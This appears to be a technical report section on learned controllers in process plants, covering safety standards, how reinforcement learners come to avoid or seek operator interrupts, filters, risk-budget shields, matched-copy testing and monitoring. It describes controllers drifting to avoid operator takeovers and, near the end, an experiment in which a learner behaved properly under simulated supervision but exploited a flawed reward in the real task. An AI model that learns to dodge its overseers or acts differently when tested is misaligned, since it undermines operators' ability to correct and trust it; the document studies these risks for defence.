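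The age of IEC 61511 is easier to misread, because IEC (2026) sells the series as a pack dated February 2026 that still contains the 2016 edition of Part 1, with a 2017 amendment. IEC (2016) describes Part 1 as the process industry's version of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, so process plants are working from a standard that predates most of the research on learned responses to interrupts.

The documents on AI in functional safety are newer and less settled.

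| Document | Status in late 2026 | Type |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, Parts 1 and 3 | 2010 edition applies; third edition in its final vote | Requirements |
| IEC 61511-1 | 2016 edition with 2017 amendment | Requirements |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in January 2024 | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440-1 | In preparation when last listed | Requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440-3 | Committee draft; comment period closed in April 2026 | Worked examples |

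### Learned software inside and outside the safety function

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, distinguishes three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in controlling equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for developing safety functions. A learned reactor controller with an ordinary pressure trip is an example of the second. As the certification firm Nemko points out, TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance and imposes no requirements. The TS 22440 series is meant to set requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 will cover the same three uses, and engineers should apply it together with the existing functional safety standards.

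Software inside a safety function must meet stricter requirements. The third edition of IEC 61508 will sort AI software into three technology classes. Roughly, engineers can develop and check class I software with existing functional safety methods. Class II software needs additional methods, which experts can specify. For class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a voting draft of Part 1, applies the standard to class I software, and to class II software with the extra requirements of TS 22440, but not to class III software.

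A small table of action values that engineers freeze and inspect entry by entry might fall into class I or II. A neural network that keeps learning in service would probably fall into class III today. In that case, a company that used it to perform a safety function couldn't claim compliance with the new edition.

A note in the draft also allows a safety integrity level (SIL) for the *hardware* that runs software of any class, including class III. A vendor could truthfully advertise a learned controller on SIL 3 hardware, but the rating would describe how often the processor fails, not what the network learns from operator takeovers.

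The practical choice for most companies is to keep the learned controller out of the safety function. Designers then only have to meet the conditions for ordinary controllers, which were written long before controllers that change in service became a concern.

### Emergency stops and European law

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, requires the stop to be available at all times and to override every other function. Resetting the button must not by itself restart the machine. An emergency stop can't replace guards and automatic protection, because a person has to notice the danger before they can press the button.

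Engineers can rate the control circuit behind the button with ISO 13849-1, which sets five performance levels, a to e, by the rate of dangerous failures per hour. Level e requires fewer than one dangerous failure per ten million hours. Orseau and Armstrong's compliance probability θ should not be used in this circuit, because a controller that deliberately ignores some stops violates the priority rule the first time it does so.

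The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, has specific rules for control systems that learn. As corrected in 2023, it applies from 20 January 2027. Where a control system has "self-evolving behaviour" and some autonomy, manufacturers must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space and make it possible to correct the machine at all times. An independent body must assess any safety component that uses this kind of machine learning to perform a safety function. A learned controller that only saves energy is not such a component, but it must still meet the general requirements for control systems.

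Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require designers to let people interrupt those systems with a stop button or a similar procedure, and to let them disregard, override or reverse the systems' output. This summary of the article comes from the Singapore Consensus, an international report on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

Article 14 covers what an operator can do in the moment, but not what the controller learns from the operator's actions. The reactor controller drifts from 182 to 175 °C because operators keep taking over at the higher temperature. Its manufacturer arguably complies, since the operators can override the controller whenever they like, but nobody has told them that their overrides also train it.

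### Another meaning of interruptibility

Bengio and colleagues list "interruptibility" among ten principles for managing AI agents, and the word is likely to cause confusion. They mean that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent can't tamper with the mechanisms for doing this. They advise developers to build the stop outside the agent's reasoning and give the surrounding system control of it. They also recommend milder interventions before shutdown, such as slowing or isolating the agent.

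This is good advice, and plant engineers will recognise much of it. A hardwired trip with its own sensor already meets most of it, but some plant actions can't be undone. For example, closing a feed valve doesn't remove the reactant already in the mixture.

Safe interruptibility differs from interruptibility as Bengio and colleagues use the word. A Sarsa controller behind a hardwired trip is interruptible in their sense, but it still learns to avoid the states where people stop it. A Q-learning controller that ignores one stop in ten is not interruptible in their sense, but it could still come to satisfy Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility. A supplier who claims that a controller is "interruptible" should therefore say which property the tests or proofs cover.

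### The case for relying on the trip

An independent trip closes its valve at the pressure limit even if the controller has learned to avoid operators or seek shutdowns. One could argue that if the trip is good enough, engineers don't need to know what the controller has learned.

This argument holds for the trip's reliability but leaves out how often the plant needs the trip. Suppose the plant places 0.1 demands a year on a trip with a PFD of 0.01. The expected frequency of hazardous events is

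0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or one in a thousand years.

Now suppose the controller learns a habit that makes demands ten times as frequent:

1 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year, or one in a hundred years.

The trip is as reliable as before, but the hazardous event is now ten times as frequent. To get back to one event in a thousand years, the company would need a trip with a PFD of 0.001, which is one safety integrity level stricter.

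The starting figure of 0.1 a year leaves little room for error. It is about 0.000011 per hour, just above the lowest rate that IEC lets designers assume for an ordinary controller. Yokogawa's *IEC61508-Compliant Safety System* confirms that one demand a year is also the upper limit of low-demand mode. If demands became more frequent, engineers would have to redo the analysis with hourly failure rates.

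Multiplying the two numbers does, however, exaggerate the risk when demands are frequent. Many failures on demand come from hidden faults, such as a stuck valve, that last until somebody tests the trip. Suppose these faults arise 0.02 times a year and technicians test the trip once a year. A fault then stays hidden for six months on average, which gives the PFD of 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. An accident requires a hidden fault followed by a demand before the next test. If demands arrive at random, D times a year, the accident rate is approximately

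0.02 × [ 1 − (1 − e^(−D)) / D ]

| Demands a year | Simple multiplication | Allowing for annual tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00097 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0074 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.018 |

If the company repairs the trip after each accident, accidents of this kind can't become more frequent than faults in the trip, which occur at a rate of 0.02 a year, however often the controller sets it off. Even a controller that learned to trip the plant every week would make the plant only about 20 times as dangerous as in the original analysis. This limit is a strong argument for the independent trip, and no theorem about learning provides a comparable limit.

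A factor of 20 is still far more than most plants could accept. The ceiling also applies only to hidden faults that arise at random. Frequent trips may wear out the valve and make faults more common. A trip with the wrong limit or a valve that closes too slowly can fail on every demand of a certain type, and each additional demand of that type then adds an accident.

### Hazards outside the trip's design

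Engineers design a trip for particular events, and a learned controller may produce others. Suppose a valve takes 10 seconds to close, and the vessel can withstand 2 bar above the trip limit. The designers assumed that pressure would rise by at most 0.1 bar per second, or 1 bar while the valve closes. A controller that has learned to start up more aggressively might make the pressure rise by 0.3 bar per second. The trip would then act as specified, but the pressure would still reach 3 bar above the trip limit, which is 1 bar more than the vessel can withstand.

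Learning to avoid a trip can also be dangerous. Some reactors receive one ingredient gradually, and it reacts soon after it enters. If the reactor is too cool, the reaction slows and the ingredient accumulates. Suppose a full charge would heat the contents by 200 °C if it reacted with no cooling. A cooling failure could then add up to 10 °C if 5 percent of the charge were unreacted, and up to 80 °C if 40 percent were.

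A controller that avoids a high-temperature trip might learn to run this reactor cool. Demands on the trip would fall, and the monthly safety figures would improve. But if the reaction sped up, the trip could only shut off further feed, and enough of the ingredient would already have accumulated inside for a runaway. A reward based on how much ingredient had accumulated would discourage this, but the designers would have to foresee the problem, and if they did, they could also add a protective function for it.

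Learned behaviour can also undermine two layers of protection at once. Suppose the controller causes 0.1 dangerous deviations a year, operators miss one alarm in ten, and the trip fails on one demand in a hundred. The expected accident rate is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, assuming the layers are independent. But a controller that has learned to stay just below the alarm threshold, because operators take over when the alarm sounds, may leave them no time to act when something goes wrong. If they then always fail, the rate rises to 0.001 a year, although neither the alarm nor the trip has changed. If the controller also causes ten times as many deviations, the rate rises to 0.01 a year, a hundred times the original.

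An independent trip can't prevent any of these changes. The engineers have to find them in the hazard analysis or limit what the controller can do.

### Which version did the engineers test?

Safety engineers normally assess a particular version of a system and control later changes to it. HSE advises inspectors to look for periodic testing and for management of change, including control over who can access software functions. The third edition of IEC 61508 will add requirements for *regression testing*, in which engineers repeat earlier tests after a modification to check that nothing else has broken. The standard's software part applies to safety-related software, so an ordinary controller doesn't have to meet it. But the designers must still demonstrate the failure rate they assumed for that controller, and their evidence comes from a particular version of it.

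A controller that learns online has no fixed version. BCOOLER, which retrained its networks every day, could have gone through about 90 sets of weights in a three-month trial. Running a regression test on each set would be feasible if the test were automatic and took a few hours. A controller that updates its table every 180 seconds would have 480 versions a day.

Access control doesn't solve this problem either. An operator who presses the stop button has no permission to edit the software, but the press may change the controller's future commands. Ordinary management of change would require someone to review that modification. Bengio and colleagues raise a similar difficulty for agents that improve themselves in use, and call for risk assessments that account for the agent's continuing changes.

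Learning also makes operating experience less useful as evidence. To show with 95 percent confidence that a controller causes no more than 0.1 demands a year, engineers need about 30 years of operation without a demand, because a controller with exactly that rate would have a chance of e^(−0.1 × 30), or about 5 percent, of going that long without one. Engineers could collect this evidence in one year from 30 identical plants, but controllers that learn online begin to differ on the first day, so their records can't simply be pooled. Even at a single plant, older data may describe a policy that the controller no longer follows.

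### Why a limit theorem doesn't give a failure rate

A proof that covered all future learning could spare engineers from testing each version of a controller separately. Q-learning's guarantee holds for every pattern of interrupts, but it doesn't remove the need for these tests because it applies only in the limit, as learning continues indefinitely.

A controller that settles on the best policy in a week and one that needs a thousand years both satisfy the theorem. If the plant runs for 20 years, the second controller might cause ten demands a year throughout without contradicting the proof. A safety engineer needs a numerical bound, such as a 95 percent chance that demands stay below 0.1 a year for the next five years, whatever interrupts have occurred.

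A finite-time version of the theorem would bound lost reward but not danger, so it would help less than one might expect. Suppose a reactor earns 10 an hour, or 87,600 a year, and each demand on the trip costs 100 in lost production. An increase from 0.1 to 1 demand a year then costs 90, or about 0.1 percent of the annual margin. A guarantee that the controller earns within 1 percent of the best possible margin would therefore allow almost nine extra demands a year.

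A policy that ignores interrupts can also place more demands on the protection system than one that avoids them. If a trip is set just above the reactor's alarm, a safely interruptible controller that stays at 182 °C will probably set it off more often than one that has retreated to 175 °C. That may be acceptable if the hazard analysis uses the demand rate for 182 °C. Engineers who measured the rate after the controller had drifted to 175 °C would get too low a figure, which might no longer hold once a shift that interrupts less often took over.

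### Where a proof could support a safety case

Functional safety rests only partly on failure rates. Engineers distinguish random hardware failures, such as a worn relay, from *systematic* failures, which come from mistakes in specification, design or maintenance and recur whenever the same conditions do. IEC acknowledges in the draft that nobody can in general put a probability on systematic failures, but it still lets designers claim that a safety function meets its numerical target if they have met all the standard's requirements.

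A learned response to interrupts is a systematic failure in this sense, because the same update rule and data will produce it again. Designers therefore need to explain why it won't happen, and a proof can be part of the explanation. They can present the explanation in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The evidence has to hold for the plant's real operating environment, so a proof about an idealised plant needs further support.

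For the reactor, the main claims in such a case might look like this:

| Claim | Main evidence | What a proof could add |
|---|---|---|
| The trip fails on at most one demand in 100 | Hardware analysis and regular tests | Nothing |
| The controller causes at most 0.1 demands a year | Failure analysis, limits on its commands, operating data | Nothing directly |
| Protection covers every serious hazard the controller could create | Hazard analysis | Nothing |
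| Interrupts won't teach the controller to behave differently | Update rule, checks on the recorded data | A reason to exclude one cause of drift |

Only the last claim concerns learning from interrupts, and El Mhamdi and colleagues' condition that θ must not directly affect single updates is more useful for it than convergence. The condition applies from the first day of operation, and engineers can check it by reading the code and inspecting the log. It rules out the direct mechanism by which Sarsa learns to avoid operators, but it doesn't keep the demand rate constant, because interrupts also affect which data the controller collects.

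A proof's assumptions can also be used as design requirements. The log must contain the executed action, the recorded state must be accurate, and an interrupt must not alter the reward or end the run. Once a safety case depends on these conditions, changes to the data system matter for safety. For example, a technician who switches a logged signal from the valve's measured position to the controller's command could invalidate the proof without touching the controller. The company would therefore have to put the log under management of change, which few would otherwise think to do.

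Somebody other than the developers should check these conditions. The third edition of IEC 61508 will set minimum levels of independence for the people who verify, validate and assess a safety-related system. Ordinary controllers are exempt, but the case for independent checking applies equally to a proof. The check needs someone who knows the plant, because a mathematician can confirm that the theorem follows from its assumptions but not that the recorded valve position matches the actual one.

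The fourth claim needs no theorem if the controller is frozen. Engineers can test each retrained version before they install it, and the stop can work every time because the controller doesn't need to explore beyond it. The questions about old training data and handback remain, but a company that can freeze its controller has a guarantee from the first day, which no convergence proof for an online learner provides.

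## How can engineers prevent and detect learned responses to interrupts?

Freezing the controller is the surest way to prevent a learned response. If the plant needs an adaptive controller, engineers have to control what enters the training data and how updates use it. They can also test for a learned response by training copies with and without interrupts and comparing them.

### Freezing and retraining

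A frozen controller slowly goes out of date, so engineers usually compromise by retraining it offline and installing each new version only after a review. This gives them time to correct the logs, but the new version can still learn from operator takeovers.

Reviewers should compare each version with the original release as well as with its predecessor. If they accept any change of up to 3 °C in the reactor's preferred temperature, the controller could move from 182 to 179.5, 177 and finally 175 °C in three updates, each of which would pass. A comparison with the original would flag the second update. Somebody would then have to explain the change, which may have a good reason, such as an ageing catalyst.

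### What to record and how to use it

Each record should contain the proposed action, the executed action as measured at the plant, and a flag identifying whatever replaced the proposal. It should also mark whether the run truly ended or learned control only paused. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a learner that stores both actions and trains its critic on the executed one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the same.

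This advice suits off-policy learners best. Krasowski and colleagues point out that on-policy learners are meant to learn from actions chosen by their current policy, so learning from the proposed action may suit them better. But when an operator takes over, that would attribute the results of the operator's action to the action the controller proposed. Off-policy learning is therefore probably better for a plant with frequent takeovers.

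The update should use a one-step lookahead with the action the base policy would choose next. If the plant has a permanent safety filter, the software should first pass this action through the filter, as the Koopman learner does. For example, suppose a step earns 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. In the next state, the controller proposes opening a valve to 100 percent (estimated value 12). The filter would limit it to 80 percent (value 10), but an operator sets it to 20 percent (value 4).

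| Action used in the look-ahead | Target for the earlier step | What the learner takes into account |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed, 100% | 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8 | Neither filter nor operator |
| Proposed, then filtered, 80% | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | The filter only |
| Executed, 20% | 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 | Filter and operator |

Designers will usually want the middle row. To get it, the software must keep running both the base policy and the filter while the operator has control.

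The convergence argument for a table-based Q-learner with a fixed filter still works if the learner takes the maximum only over permitted actions. Krasowski and colleagues describe the same restriction for DQN. The restriction also makes exploration easier because the controller need not try actions that the filter always blocks, though it must still try the permitted actions in states where operators repeatedly intervene.

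### Why a filter differs from an operator

A controller can reasonably learn about a permanent filter as part of the plant, but it should not learn about operator overrides, which may reflect a maintenance job, nervous operators or a faulty alarm.

This holds only if the filter is permanent. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that a controller trained with a filter may perform badly without it. In the valve example, action aliasing gives the controller no training signal to stop proposing 100 percent, so the valve will open fully if someone later bypasses the filter.

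*Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists three ways to combine a filter with learning. Designers can add the filter only at deployment, which is simple, but the controller may never learn to act safely on its own. They can filter the controller's actions during training, which makes exploration safer but lets it become dependent on the filter. Or they can filter during training and also give the controller information about the filter's corrections, so that it learns to propose safe actions directly.

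### A filter that costs nothing in the long run

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI) proves that a perfect filter doesn't reduce performance in the long run, although many engineers expect filters to do so. The proof starts with a set of failure states that the system must never enter. The *maximal safe set* contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure forever. A *perfect filter* leaves an action alone if it keeps the system inside this set and replaces it otherwise.

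The theorem assumes that such a filter exists and never changes, and that every training run starts inside the safe set. The system's dynamics and rewards must also stay the same over time, with rewards between fixed limits. Then three things follow:

1. The system stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever the learner proposes.
2. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted tasks of this kind also converges with the filter in place.
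3. A policy that comes within ε of the best possible reward with the filter also comes within ε of the best safe policy's reward, provided that the same filter stays in use.

The third result makes sense because a perfect filter never changes a safe action, so every safe policy remains available. An unsafe proposal has the same effect as the safe action that replaces it, so the controller can't gain by making one.

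Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of test tasks. In the first task, the car drove to a goal among pillars. In the second, it followed a circle as fast as possible inside a square wall. They trained each method five times with different random seeds and compared safety violations after 100,000 steps on the first task and 150,000 on the second.

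One filter simulated each proposed action followed by emergency actions, and accepted the proposal only if the car could reach a known safe state. With this filter, the car never hit anything. A second filter relied on a neural network's estimate of safety and let some violations through, though fewer than occurred with either unfiltered method. With both filters, the final reward matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods.

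A car is an easy case because it is safe once it stops, whereas a reactor can keep heating up after its feed valve closes. Oh et al. say they used neural approximations because the exact method for computing a safe set doesn't scale beyond six continuous state variables.

The theorem also does not limit how often the filter acts, so an optimal controller may still need frequent correction. To reduce corrections, the Koopman learner includes a penalty for proposals that the filter would have to change. On a plant, designers should exclude operator takeovers from this penalty, which is another reason to record takeovers separately from filter corrections.

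An operator isn't a perfect filter, because people override safe actions and change their habits. If designers treated the operator as one anyway, an optimal learner would find the int-optimal policy, meaning the policy that earns the most reward given the interrupts. Safe interruptibility is meant to rule out that result.

### A shield with a risk budget

In some plants, engineers can't rule out failure completely but can limit its probability. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, design a *shield* that restricts the controller's actions to keep the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state within a limit the engineers set. The engineers must know the transition probabilities of everything relevant to safety, and the number of states and actions must be finite.

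The shield first calculates an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk from each state. It then adds a risk budget to the state, starting at p. Each action must set a new budget for each possible next state. The average of these budgets can't exceed the current one, and none can be lower than the minimum risk of its state.

Suppose the current budget is 0.01, and the minimum risk is 0 at normal pressure and 0.05 at high pressure. An action that leads to high pressure 10 percent of the time needs 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so the shield allows it. An action that leads there 30 percent of the time needs 0.015, which exceeds the budget. The controller could still choose it with a probability of up to two thirds if the alternative carried no risk.

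Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that acts on the current state and budget stays within the limit p, both during and after training. If the minimum risks are exact, the best shielded policy is the best of all policies that respect the limit. If the risks are approximate, the best shielded policy's reward approaches the optimum as the bounds tighten, provided some policy has a risk strictly below p.

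Tests of the shield with PPO used six simulated environments, which had between 81 and about 100,000 states and risk limits from 0.001 to 0.05. The shielded learner stayed within the risk limit throughout training in all six. It usually learned slightly more slowly than ordinary PPO, but it learned much more slowly in two tasks that involved crossing a bridge over lava, where ordinary PPO immediately learned to take the short, dangerous route.

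This shield removes options before the controller chooses, so there is no interrupt to record. But its limit applies to each run. A plant running 100 batches a year with a limit of 0.01 per batch could have one unsafe event a year and still meet the guarantee. The method therefore seems best suited to a small, well-understood part of a plant, backed up by an independent trip.

Filters and shields both depend on a model of the plant. Krasowski and colleagues require a *conformant* model, which can be simpler than the real system but must cover all its possible safety-relevant behavior, including under disturbances. Without one, designers can't claim a hard guarantee.

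| Design choice | What it secures | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the controller | No learning from interrupts in service | No adaptation; earlier training and handback still matter |
| Retrain offline with review | A fixed version to test before each release | Slower adaptation; drift across several releases |
| Record both actions, the interrupt flag and the correct end mark | Removes known errors from the training data | Sensors at the final device; checks on the data system |
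| Look ahead with the base policy's own action | No direct effect of later takeovers on the update | Possible instability in neural networks; too little data near interrupts |
| Permanent filter or shield | Limits unsafe actions, even during training | A reliable plant model; possibly frequent corrections |

### Training matched copies

Engineers can check even a careful design for programming errors by training two copies of the controller in the same simulator, one with interrupts and one without, and comparing them once learning has stopped. The drone study instead paired flights of a policy that had already been trained.

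Both copies should start with the same weights and receive the same disturbances and exploration draws. The simulator needs a separate stream of random numbers for each source of randomness, including the interrupts. With a single stream, the first interrupt would use up a number and shift every later disturbance in that copy, so the two copies would no longer face the same conditions.

Engineers also need several uninterrupted copies that differ only in their seeds, because neural networks trained without any interrupts may still propose different actions. An interrupted copy is suspicious only if it differs from these copies by more than they differ from each other. Möhn's experience with cart-pole shows how easily someone can mistake this variation for an effect of interrupts.

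The comparison can start with a fixed set of perhaps 1,000 states, many of them close to an alarm or trip. Engineers choose the states before training and record each copy's output for each one. Since the inputs are identical, any difference in output comes from what the copies learned. If the reactor's copies match at 160 °C but differ around 182 °C, takeovers are a likely cause. A recurrent controller needs fixed sequences of readings instead of single states.

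Next, the engineers run both copies with operator interrupts switched off and count how often each one enters the region where interrupts used to happen. With interrupts on, each takeover would move the plant out of that region and distort the count. The engineers also count demands on the simulated safety system. A fall in either count matters as much as a rise, because the reactor controller that retreats to 175 °C has also learned from its operators.

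A difference may come from missing data rather than a wrong update, since the interrupted copy has less data from the interrupted region. To check, engineers can train another uninterrupted copy and randomly delete as many steps from each region of its data as the interrupts removed from the interrupted copy's data. If this new copy matches the interrupted one, missing data probably explains the difference. Longer training should also shrink an effect of missing data, but not the permanent bias of ordinary Sarsa.

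### Testing the test with wrong logs

Finding no difference means little if the test can't detect one. To check that it can, engineers should repeat the test with deliberately wrong logs, such as logs that record proposed actions instead of executed ones or mark trips as termination.

If the test compares only actions, the fault must be large enough to change them. In the earlier example of high and low load, logging the proposed action changes the controller's choice only if operators stop more than 20 percent of high-load attempts, so the simulated operators should stop perhaps 30 percent. Comparing the value estimates as well would reveal the fault at lower rates.

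In another example, marking trips as termination changed the choice once trips were more frequent than one in 81 steps, so a simulated rate of one in 40 should expose that fault. Engineers should also include a fault that makes interrupts attractive, such as recording no penalty for a shutdown when every running step is penalized, because a test for avoidance alone would miss it.

### How many runs the test needs

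Suppose p₁ is the share of runs with a demand on the safety system for copies trained without interrupts, and p₂ is the share for copies trained with them. The standard approximation for the number of runs per arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change of this size. For a rise from 2 to 4 percent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 runs per arm.

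| Share of runs with a demand, without interrupts | With interrupts | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | about 135 |
| 2% | 4% | about 1,140 |
| 2% | 3% | about 3,820 |
| 0.2% | 0.4% | about 11,700 |

Conrad and colleagues used 500 pairs per setting, which was enough to detect the large effects they found. But with 500 runs per arm, a test can reliably detect an increase from 2 percent only if the rate rises to at least a little over 5 percent.

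Matching can reduce the sample size needed. Suppose 1 percent of pairs have a demand only in the uninterrupted arm, 3 percent only in the interrupted arm, and 1 percent in both. The rates are again 2 and 4 percent, but about 780 pairs are now enough. Matched runs become less alike over time, so it is safer to plan for 1,140.

If a test produces no demands, engineers can still calculate an upper limit on the rate. If the true rate were 0.1 percent per run, the chance of no demands in 3,000 independent runs would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Zero demands in 3,000 runs therefore bounds the rate at about 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. If each run simulates one day, this bound still allows 0.37 demands a year. Bounding the rate at 0.1 a year would take 30 simulated years without a demand, or about 11,000 runs.

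Oh and colleagues' experiment had five training runs without a violation. By the same calculation, this only shows that the chance of a violation per run is below about 45 percent, so the main reason to trust their filter has to be the argument that it is valid.

These figures assume independent runs, but a thousand runs of one trained copy are weak evidence about another copy. Suppose engineers train 20 copies per arm and run each 57 times, for 1,140 runs. If runs of the same copy have a correlation of 0.05, each arm provides only as much information as 1,140 / (1 + 56 × 0.05) = 300 independent runs. Matching 1,140 independent runs would take about 76 copies per arm, each run 57 times. Training that many neural networks may be expensive, but training with only one or two seeds would leave the main question unanswered.

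### What a simulator cannot show

Simulated operators take over according to programmed rules, but real operators respond to sounds, smells and recent incidents. Engineers can vary the pattern of simulated takeovers, and should include a pattern that depends on something missing from the controller's readings. They still won't know which pattern their own operators will follow. The simulator may also be inaccurate near a trip, where real data are scarce.

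The simulator also writes its own logs, so a perfect result doesn't test the plant's data system, which engineers have to check separately. During commissioning, an operator can take over at a known time and set a valve to a known position, and an engineer can check every field in the resulting records.

A controller may even behave differently when someone tests it. Langlois and Everitt let a learner choose between a simulated and a real task, both with a flawed reward that it could exploit. If it chose the real task, a supervisor first simulated its policy and stopped it if it exploited the flaw in simulation. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy learned to behave properly in simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa tried to exploit it in both, so the supervisor caught them. Langlois and Everitt consider these two algorithms arguably preferable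 because their behaviour reveals the faulty reward.

That learner could tell simulation from reality, and a plant controller might also be able to if the simulated sensors have too little noise. A more ordinary risk is that engineers retrain a controller until some version happens to pass. They should reserve some test states and interrupt patterns for a final test that they run only once.

### What to monitor after release

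Since the simulator leaves these gaps, engineers should keep watching the real plant. The most useful records are:

- the proposed, filtered and executed actions, with the time and cause of every interrupt
- the hours spent near alarms and trips, separated by shift and product
- the number and size of the filter's corrections
- demands on each protective function per operating hour
- deviations in the first hours after handback
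- each new version's proposals on the fixed test states, compared with the original release

A drop in takeovers can come from a change in the operators or in the controller. If operators usually take over the reactor 100 times a month, random variation is about 10 either way, so a drop to 70 is probably real. If the reactor still spends as many hours at 182 °C as before, the operators have probably become less quick to intervene. If those hours have fallen too, the controller may have learned to avoid that temperature.

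Demands on the trip are too rare to give an early warning. If the expected rate is 0.1 a year, two demands in one year should prompt an investigation, because that would happen by chance less than once in 200 years. But a doubling of the rate to 0.2 a year could go unnoticed for decades. Filter corrections and hours near the limits accumulate much faster, so they can reveal a change long before the trip record does.
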